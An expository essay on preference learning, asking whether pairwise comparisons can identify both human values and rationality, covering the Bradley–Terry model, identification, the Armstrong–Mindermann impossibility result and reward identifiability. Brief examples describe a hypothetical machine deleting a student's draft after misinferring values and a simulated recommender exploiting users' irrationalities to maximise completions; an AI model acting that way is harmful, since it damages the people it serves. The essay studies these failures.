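# Can pairwise preference data identify both human values and human rationality?

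## Pairwise comparisons and the two unknowns behind them

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from the preferences they express. Its usual data are pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two options a person prefers. The options might be two dishes, two train routes or two paragraphs from a language model. In one of the main approaches, each option has a number, its utility, that represents how much the person values it, and the person tends to pick the option with the higher utility. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces this approach to economics. Nobody observes the utilities, so the statistician has to use the answers to infer utilities that could have produced them.

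The words "tends to" hide a second unknown. Annotators, the people whose comparisons serve as data, sometimes misread, get tired, press the wrong button, or face two options so close that they would answer differently tomorrow. Their answers therefore depend both on what they value and on how reliably they express it. Someone who picks tea over coffee six times in ten may like tea slightly more, or may like it much more and answer carelessly.

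### From answers to a reward model

Pairwise comparisons matter in AI largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem by asking people to compare examples of behavior. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment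 took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a neural network that gives a number to each moment of a clip, so that the clips people preferred had the higher totals as far as possible. Meanwhile, a second network learned to behave in ways that earned high scores from the reward model. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

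The same method is used for text. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 of them, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. Since then, some interfaces have allowed ties and others have used an eight-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", but almost everyone reduces the result to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training, as Lambert points out in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Lambert adds that people are asked to compare answers because judging which of two is better is far easier than writing a good one.

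The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two contractors can disagree because one made a mistake or because they have different preferences, so the agreement rate alone doesn't measure how error-prone they were.

Two older approaches also try to recover values from what people do. One of them, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), starts from behaviour in a task, such as a demonstration of how to steer a robot, and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour a sensible choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a comparison as a choice between two options the person has seen, and a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done. A demonstration is therefore more informative, because it counts against many alternatives at once, but also riskier, because the researcher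 has to guess what the alternatives were. Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and there is a proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their rationality.

The other approach is revealed preference, which economists since Paul Samuelson in 1938 have used to infer people's preferences from their choices, typically what a shopper buys at given prices and income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recounts its central result, Sydney Afriat's 1967 proof that some utility function fits a finite set of such choices if and only if they satisfy a certain consistency condition. The classical theory has no error term, so no utility function fits a shopper who breaks the condition, though economists have since built theories of mistaken choice. Preference learning from comparisons assumes that people sometimes reverse their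 choices, and it uses how often they do so as information about how far apart the two options are.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To use reversals this way, one needs a rule connecting utilities to frequencies. Nearly all reward modelling uses the Bradley–Terry model. With the rationality parameter written out, it is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

where u(a) and u(b) are the utilities of the two options and β, the rationality parameter, is zero or positive. If the utilities are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. As a pulls ahead of b the probability climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The formula is easier to handle after a change of scale. The odds of a over b are the chance of choosing a divided by the chance of choosing b, and taking the natural logarithm of the odds leaves

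log-odds of a over b = β(u(a) − u(b)).

So the log-odds are simply the gap in utility multiplied by β.

β determines how strongly that gap governs the choice. If two options are exactly one unit of utility apart, an annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, picking the higher-utility one 50% of the time. This rises to 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, and at β = 10 the annotator errs about once in 22,000 answers. A high β makes an annotator "rational" only in the narrow sense that their answers closely track their own utilities, so someone with terrible taste who consistently follows it also has a high β.

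Most statements of the model leave out β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everybody. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the probability depends on the unscaled difference in utilities, as it does in the formulas that Christiano and colleagues and the InstructGPT team used to train their reward models. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), one of the exceptions, gives each person a separate β, called the "inverse temperature".

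That name comes from physics, as does the name of the general rule behind the formula. Under Boltzmann rationality, a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), however many options there are. With only a and b on offer, the probability of a is exp(βu(a)) divided by exp(βu(a)) + exp(βu(b)), and dividing top and bottom by exp(βu(a)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues use the general rule for both comparisons and demonstrations, and they justify it as follows. Suppose a person settles for "good enough", so that the average choice falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Of all the patterns of choice with that shortfall, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses. The larger the shortfall, the lower the β. As β grows without limit, the person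 chooses only among the best options, and each answer means that the chosen option is at least as good as the rejected one.

These ideas predate machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that people report whichever impression is stronger. He assumed that the variation follows the normal (Gaussian) distribution. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model to rate chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the model from the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on which other options are available.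 If the axiom holds, each option has a positive "strength" and people choose in proportion to strength. In the version without β, utility is the logarithm of strength.

Thurstone's model agrees with Luce's axiom if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one. Gumbel noise produces exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and β is then one divided by the scale of the noise, so the noisier an annotator's impressions, the lower the β. Hamilton and colleagues note that the choice between the two distributions rarely changes the fitted results much.

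In this model, the error rate falls toward zero as the gap in utility grows, but real annotators also make mistakes on easy questions. In the experiments that brought the method to deep reinforcement learning, Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random regardless of the clips. This caps the probability of preferring the better clip at 95%, so β alone does not fully describe the person's errors.

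### What identification means

An analyst who wants to learn both the utilities and β could face two different obstacles. The first is having too few answers. If an annotator prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. If the annotator still prefers A 73% of the time after 10,000 comparisons, the range shrinks to roughly 72% to 74%, and more answers would shrink it further.

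The other obstacle does not shrink with more data. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind, combined with the model's assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. The term goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed a thought experiment in 1949 that Manski (2022) quotes at length in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. We pretend to know the exact probability distribution that generates the observations, which no finite sample could supply, and ask what would still be in doubt. For pairwise comparisons, this means pretending to know exactly how often the annotator prefers each option to every other option. If two different sets of utilities and β imply the same frequencies, no number of further comparisons between those options can tell them apart.

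The classic case is about pig iron. According to Lewbel's *The Identification Zoo* (2018), the economist Philip Wright was apparently the first to recognise, in 1915, that what looked like an oddly upward-sloping demand curve in the price data was really the supply curve, traced out as demand shifted. Each recorded price and quantity depended on both supply and demand, so another decade of similar records would not have helped separate them.

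Preference learning has a mild form of the same problem. Adding 5 to every utility in the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because only differences between utilities enter the formula. The overall level of utility is therefore not identified, and analysts set it by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that responses written by the contractors scored zero on average. This failure is harmless when the goal is to choose among the options, since the shift doesn't change the differences between them.

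A larger sample does not fix the identification failures that matter. Manski allows two remedies, stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. Some assumptions are always needed because, as Lewbel stresses, identification always requires a model. For example, we can ask whether comparisons identify an annotator's utilities only if we assume that the annotator has utilities and that some rule connects them to the answers.

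### One annotator and three options

A small example makes the question concrete. One annotator compares three responses, A, B and C, again and again. The annotator prefers A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. Treat these as the true long-run rates, so that sample size is not an issue. (This is an idealisation. Few real annotators answer the same question hundreds of times, and those who did would start to remember their earlier answers.)

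Converting the percentages to log-odds gives:

| Comparison | Preferred | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 0.73 / 0.27 ≈ 2.7 | about 1 |
| B over C | 73% | 0.73 / 0.27 ≈ 2.7 | about 1 |
| A over C | 88% | 0.88 / 0.12 ≈ 7.3 | about 2 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds value is β times a gap in utility. If β = 1, the gaps are 1, 1 and 2. Only the gaps affect the model's predictions, so we can set C's utility to 0, which makes B's 1 and A's 2. With these utilities, the formula gives 73%, 73% and 88%, which fits the data to within rounding.

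The model cannot fit every set of percentages. The utility gap between A and C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so the log-odds must add up too. Here they do, since 1 + 1 = 2. Had the annotator preferred A to C only 73% of the time, the log-odds would have been 1, 1 and 1, and no utilities could have reproduced them at any β. This constraint gets stricter as options are added. Three options give three percentages, which the model has to match with two free gaps, while a hundred options give 4,950 percentages and only 99 gaps, by the count in Fang and colleagues. The model also cannot fit an annotator whose preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

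This annotator passes, so the answers are consistent with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a rationality parameter of 1. But β = 1 is a conventional choice, not an estimate from the annotator's answers, and other combinations might also fit. Can anyone work out the annotator's values, rationality, both, or neither from these three percentages?

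## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from rationality

A more general version of this question arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the data can include everything a person does rather than just three percentages. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They showed that if we know nothing about how rational a person is, even complete knowledge of their behaviour is consistent with every possible set of values. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual solution to such problems, fails here.

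### Planners, rewards and policies

The argument uses three objects. A person's *policy* is what they would do in every situation they could face. Their *reward* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what they value. Their *planner* is the function that turns the reward into the policy. The planner therefore includes all their foresight, laziness, confusion and bias. For example, a perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward, while a procrastinator's planner returns a policy that puts things off. Boltzmann rationality with a given β is also a planner.

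The planner is p, the reward is R and the policy is π. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy, or a *decomposition* of it, if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with that planner and reward would do exactly what this person does. As in Koopmans's thought experiment, we suppose that the researcher already knows π perfectly and only has to find out which compatible pair is the true one.

Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. The natural decomposition is that they like coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and act accordingly. Now suppose the reward is instead 1 for tea in the morning and coffee in the evening, and 0 for what they actually drink. A planner that returns "coffee in the morning, tea in the evening" whatever reward it receives still turns this reward into the observed policy. The same construction works for any policy and any reward, so there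 is always a planner that connects them. This also applies to annotators, because answering comparisons is behaviour.

The planner in the proof is absurd, because it describes a person whose wants have no effect on what they do. But a researcher can only rule it out by knowing something about human planners that the behaviour doesn't show. A Bayesian calculation has the same problem, because the probability of a policy given a reward is a weighted average over all the planners, and someone has to choose the weights first. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

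### Three degenerate decompositions

Some compatible pairs are so easy to construct that they exist for any policy at all. These are the "degenerate" pairs:

| Pair | Reward | Planner | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for any other action | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep the person doing what they do now, mistakes included |
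| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for any other action | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop the person from doing any of it |

All three pairs predict the coffee drinker's behaviour perfectly. Under the greedy pair, the person never makes a mistake, because the reward counts every slip as something they wanted. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both parts negated.

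This double negation works on any pair of a planner p and a reward R. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If some pair describes a person correctly, then another pair fits their behaviour equally well, in which they want the exact opposite of everything and reliably fail to get it.

Opposite rewards can also both seem like sensible explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, and only one hand that Bob could have would beat it. She calls. She may want the money and think she probably has the better cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the winning hand. The two rewards are exact negatives in this round, but both lead her to call. Armstrong and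 Mindermann note that someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell which reward she has, if they knew what the parts of that procedure stood for.

### The cost of guessing wrong

If the researcher builds a machine to serve this person, the standard measure of how badly it does is *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have achieved under the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a bound on regret for a machine that sees its reward through a sensor that may distort it in any way. Behaviour filtered through an unknown planner is a distorted signal of the same kind. In both cases, whatever the machine does, there is a reward it cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

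The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Rewards run from 0 to 1 at each of t steps, and the opposite of a reward r is 1 − r, so the totals under the two add up to t. For the reward with the widest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m, that gap is the largest possible regret. If the machine collects a total of G under this reward, its regret is M − G. Under the opposite reward, the best achievable total is t − m and the machine collects t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half the largest possible regret. With ten steps, a best total of 9, a worst of 1 and a machine that collects 6, the regrets are 3 and 5, against a maximum of 8.

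Hedging cannot bring the guarantee below half, and a machine that doesn't hedge can do worse. If it assumes the reward is R and maximises R when the reward is actually −R, it gets the lowest possible total. This is the worst case, and the theorem does not establish how likely it is.

Results like this one, which show that no method is guaranteed to do well without assumptions, are called "no free lunch" theorems. A referee for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), wrote that the paper's no-free-lunch result was essentially the theorem of Everitt and colleagues and that the new contribution was the part about simplicity.

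### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists always have more theories than their data can separate, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. The most general formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A researcher could give each decomposition a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. This kind of preference avoids the conclusions of most no-free-lunch theorems, but not of this one. The reason is easiest to see with made-up numbers.

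Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits to write down. Running its planner on its reward produces the person's policy, so a program only slightly longer, say by a hundred bits, outputs the policy. Another hundred bits are enough to wrap that policy in a planner that ignores its input and to add a reward of zero. This is the indifferent pair, and it is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest pair. The greedy pair instead wraps the policy in a reward that gives 1 if the action matches the policy, and adds a short loop that searches for the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added. So all three are close to the minimum, however complicated the person is.

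Negation is cheaper still. Whatever the true decomposition looks like, its exact opposite costs two more minus signs.

Further observation doesn't help either, since compatible pairs make identical predictions and no evidence can shift the odds between them. Physics has the same problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the simplicity result, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour one theory over the other, but this is harmless because an engineer could use either. The choice between two rewards that predict the same behaviour does matter, because a machine that maximises one may do the opposite of a machine that maximises the other.

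Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other definitions of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent pair, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. They also sketch a proof that this measure does not rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner can read the code that computes the reward. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but one can then use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

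### Which parts are proved

The compatibility of every reward with every policy and the regret bound are both theorems. The simplicity results are also theorems, but they depend on a condition about the language in which programs are written. A program's length varies with the language, and one could design a language in which the true decomposition is the single character 0 and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which wrapping a policy and negating a pair add at most a small number of bits. There is no accepted definition of a reasonable language, but the condition is fairly mild, because any ordinary programming language can express a minus sign briefly and a language designed to favour the true decomposition would already contain the answer.

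A bigger gap is that showing the degenerate pairs are near the minimum doesn't show that the reasonable pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is far from it. The second claim is a conjecture with informal support. One argument for it is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full decomposition would have to record why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. A decomposition has to take sides in these disagreements, and the policy doesn't contain the information needed to do so. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

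The intricacy of human bias seems to me the weakest of these considerations.

The policy reflects all those biases, so it is just as intricate. The relevant comparison is between the reasonable pair and the shortest program for the behaviour. If brains compute something like wants and then something like plans, that program might contain the reasonable pair. The disagreements about rationality are better evidence because they point to information that the policy lacks, but they don't establish how much. The referee who credited the earlier theorem to Everitt's team also asked for more rigorous support for this point in an earlier draft, and found the authors' reply convincing.

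The negation result holds without the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be longer by only two minus signs. That difference depends on the programming language, not on the person.

### Adding assumptions back

Predicting what people will do does not remove the need to separate their values from their rationality. Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiments, considered a researcher with a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table is enough to build a machine that performs as well as the person. A machine that performs better also needs a way to distinguish the behaviour it should keep from the mistakes it should discard. More accurate predictions of behaviour don't supply that, which is why Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair".

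Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that recovering values takes *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as valuing something or as making a mistake that behaviour alone cannot confirm. People must rely on them too. The theorem applies to anyone who watches anyone else, and yet we often agree about what our friends want and when they have slipped up. (People's opinions of their own mistakes are one possible source, though these can shift with something as slight as the order of the questions.)

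The strongest such assumption is that the person always acts optimally. Rewards remain ambiguous even then, as researchers knew long before they considered the planner. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) splits this ambiguity into two parts. The first is a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so treating them as the same loses nothing. The second comes from watching the person in too few settings. Someone who always walks to x by the shortest route may care only about x, or may also like y, but less than x. If the walls were moved so that x was eleven steps away and y was four, their choice might reveal which.

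Amin and Singh proved that a researcher who can design the environments freely can remove this second kind of ambiguity quickly. The researcher offers the person choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and keeps pairing the winners until only the best state remains. The researcher then finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the person chooses between getting that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the researcher adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. With 1,000 states and a precision of one part in a hundred, this takes fewer than thirty environments.

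But every step assumes that the person chooses what they prefer. If they always chose what they liked least, the procedure would return the negative of their true reward, and the error would be undetectable from the data. Observing them in more environments would not help, because maximising a reward and minimising its negative produce the same behaviour in every environment.

### Listing the biases in advance

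People don't always choose optimally, so a natural compromise is to list the ways they might depart from optimal choice and infer their values and these departures together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a kind of inconsistency over time. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. Yet they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. "Naive" discounters don't foresee this change, while "sophisticated" ones do and plan around it.

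In one episode, set on a grid of streets with restaurants, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd whichever she prefers, because the doughnut shop has another branch nearer to where she started. The researchers gave equal prior weight to a range of utilities, beliefs, degrees of impatience and levels of random noise, and calculated which combinations best explained her path. Either her choices were very noisy, or she was a naive discounter who preferred the cafe, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

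Given three episodes in which the same person chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, the program assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for the doughnuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. The choice of planners therefore led to opposite preferences being inferred from the same data.

There was no true preference against which to check the program's reversal, so Evans and colleagues asked people. Of the 50 who saw the three episodes, 54% (with a margin of error of 7 points) thought the person preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split. The other experiments gave better support. When 120 people rated explanations of the single episodes, they gave the highest scores to yielding to temptation or avoiding it. When others wrote their own explanations, the three most common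 types matched the program's top three. This shows that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and so rest on some of the same normative assumptions.

The method avoids the impossibility result because it considers only a short list of planners. None of them ignores the reward, and the noise parameter ranges from random choice to perfect choice, never to a preference for the worse option. Including a bias in the list can even help identify the reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever their reward, so their behaviour reveals nothing about it. An optimist risks the hole to reach the prize they value more, which reveals their preference.

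A program that leaves a human bias out of its model can infer the wrong values and cause harm by acting on them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

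### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner instead of choosing it from a list. They trained a neural network that takes a maze and a reward and returns a policy. They knew that this could not work without assumptions, so they assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the researcher already knows the reward in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. To build in near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

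They tested this on 12 simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 mazes. Six were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Each method learned from 8,000 policies. They then measured how much of the maximum true reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward, and how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls moved.

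| Where the planner came from | Share of maximum reward, average over demonstrators | Actions predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

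The bottom row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without the assumption of near-optimality, the network predicted actions better than any other method but recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrators wanted. A researcher who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worst at this.

The researchers reached mixed conclusions about learned planners, because a neural network plans only approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, against 86% to 89% for the learned ones. The exact planner also did better on all five demonstrators who were biased but not noisy, even though using it meant wrongly assuming they were optimal. With noisy demonstrators, its performance could fall sharply, to 8.7% for the Boltzmann-rational one. The advantage of exact planning therefore depended heavily on the demonstrator,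 and all the demonstrators were simulations whose biases the researchers had written.

### Learning the irrationalities instead

A system that predicts people well without knowing what they value may also be dangerous to them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) illustrates this with a simulated video recommender. Each video has five features that appeal to a user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences and Δ_p is its distance from the user's weaknesses. The user benefits only from a good match with their preferences. Each day the recommender picks one of 1,000 videos, and its only objective is that the user finishes it.

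The formula treats the two distances identically, so swapping the labels "preference" and "irrationality" leaves every probability the same. We therefore cannot tell from a record of what people finish which features they value.

A recommender with full information about its users got them to finish 77% of the videos, but their average reward was −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. A recommender that always chose the video the user would most prefer got them to finish only 46%, with a reward of about +3. When recommenders started with partial information, the reward drifted towards −2.4 as they learned. Those given only the users' irrationalities did the most harm at the start, and those given only the users' preferences did the least. The exact figures follow from the formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they don't measure any real service. But Gorman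 and Armstrong also cite a field experiment in which people clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system built to maximise clicks would have made that problem worse.

This is a difficulty for any plan to learn people's biases first and then infer their values. Gorman and Armstrong recommend teaching a system people's values directly, using normative assumptions as labelled examples, before it learns much about their weaknesses. They add that listing all those assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex.

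## What comparisons reveal when the annotator's rationality is known

Pairwise comparisons are much more informative if the analyst already knows how the annotator's values turn into answers. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the analyst knows the annotator's rationality, β, and the annotator will answer any number of questions. Dividing each pair's log-odds by β then gives the difference in utility between the two options, so only the overall level of utility remains unknown.

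Comparisons can leave more undetermined when the options are courses of action in a task, because the annotator judges each course of action as a whole while the analyst wants a reward for each step. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much unlimited comparisons and unlimited demonstrations determine about the reward in such tasks, provided the person follows the assumed choice rule.

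### Grouping rewards that produce the same data

Their method treats a source of data as a function f that maps a reward R to everything a person with that reward would do or answer. For demonstrations, f(R) is a policy. For comparisons, f(R) is a full list of how often each option would beat each other option. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Enough data from that source will always separate rewards in different groups, but no amount can separate rewards within a group.

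The intended use of the reward can also be written as a function, g. For instance, g(R) might be the set of best policies under R. The ambiguity in the data does not affect that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so that every reward in a group leads to the same result.

In the tasks they study, a person in state s takes an action a and arrives in a state s′, which may depend on chance. The reward for this step is R(s, a, s′). Each reward is multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The sum of the discounted rewards over a whole course of events, or trajectory, is the trajectory's return.

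Someone walks from home to the office, either through the park or along the street, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The step from the park to the office is worth 4, the step from home to the street is worth 1, and the other steps are worth 0. The park route has a return of 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the street route has a return of 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

An optimal demonstrator takes the park route every time. This shows that the park route is better, but not by how much. The street could be worth 1.9 or −50. More generally, an optimal policy is compatible with every reward that makes the same actions best.

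A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the park route 73% of the time, and from that frequency the analyst can calculate that the two routes' returns differ by 1. But the analyst still can't tell when the reward arrives. Suppose entering the park is worth 2 and leaving it is worth 0. The returns are still 2 and 1, so the demonstrator behaves as before.

This is an example of *potential shaping*. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward with

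R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential adds reward when the person enters a state and subtracts an equivalent amount when they leave it. In the example, the park has a potential of 4 and every other place has a potential of 0. Entering the park adds 0.5 × 4 = 2. Leaving it subtracts 4, which is equivalent to subtracting 2 at the start of the walk, so the two cancel.

The other ambiguity in noisy demonstrations involves chance. Suppose the person can also take a bus that is late half the time. The ride might be worth 1 either way, or it might be worth 3 when the bus is on time and −1 when it is late. Both rewards average 1, and the person has to decide whether to board before knowing if the bus will be late, so they act the same way under both. Skalse and colleagues call this *redistribution over successor states*. It can change R(s, a, s′) in any way that keeps its average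 over s′ the same.

Comparisons can remove both ambiguities. An annotator with β = 1 who watches a late ride and an on-time ride has no preference if both are worth 1, but chooses the on-time ride 98% of the time if they are worth −1 and 3. Short clips also settle when the park's reward arrives. If it comes on leaving, a clip of someone entering the park is worth 0 and loses to a clip of someone setting out along the street 73% of the time. If it comes on entering, the park clip is worth 2 and wins 73% of the time. (This assumes that annotators judge a clip only by the reward inside it, and not by where it leads.)

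The results for each source are as follows, where c is any positive number and S′ is the next state, which may be random.

| Data | Rewards R′ that fit as well as R | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, taking every optimal action at least sometimes | All that make the same actions optimal | For some function Ψ, E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′)] − Φ(s) |
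| Noisy comparisons of clips | Only R itself | R′ = R |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states | R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Always rescaling; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | R′ = cR always fits |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least rescaling and potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states | R′ = c(R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) always fits |
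| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly rescaling and potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states | R′ = c(R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) |

In every row, the reward for impossible steps can also vary freely. The condition on starting states is needed because shaping lowers the return of every trajectory by the potential of the state where it begins. An annotator can compare a walk that starts at home with one that starts at a hotel, but a demonstrator never chooses between those starting points.

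The third row is the best result for pairwise comparisons, and its proof takes one line. Let P be the chance that the annotator prefers a clip of a single step to an empty clip, whose return is 0. Then

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

If the annotator prefers the step 88% of the time and β = 1, the step is worth 2.

Real annotators never compare a clip with an empty one. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises all their returns equally, so the constant can't be inferred from comparisons. The constant matters if the person or machine can affect how long the task lasts, because an extra point per step may make stalling worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues leave open the effect of limiting clip length.

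### Using the reward somewhere else

Most of these ambiguities are harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment, because shaping, redistribution and rescaling all leave the best actions unchanged. Demonstrations are therefore enough for this purpose, even though they leave more about the reward function undetermined than noisy comparisons do.

The conclusion changes if the environment changes. Suppose the bus is now late 90% of the time. If every ride is worth 1, the average is still 1. If an on-time ride is worth 3 and a late one −1, the average falls to −0.6, and the person should perhaps walk. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed, the old demonstrations are compatible with any average reward in the new environment.

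The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because then there is nothing to redistribute. Many researchers define rewards that way for convenience. But if the person cares whether the bus is late and the model's states don't record it, this definition leaves out part of what they value.

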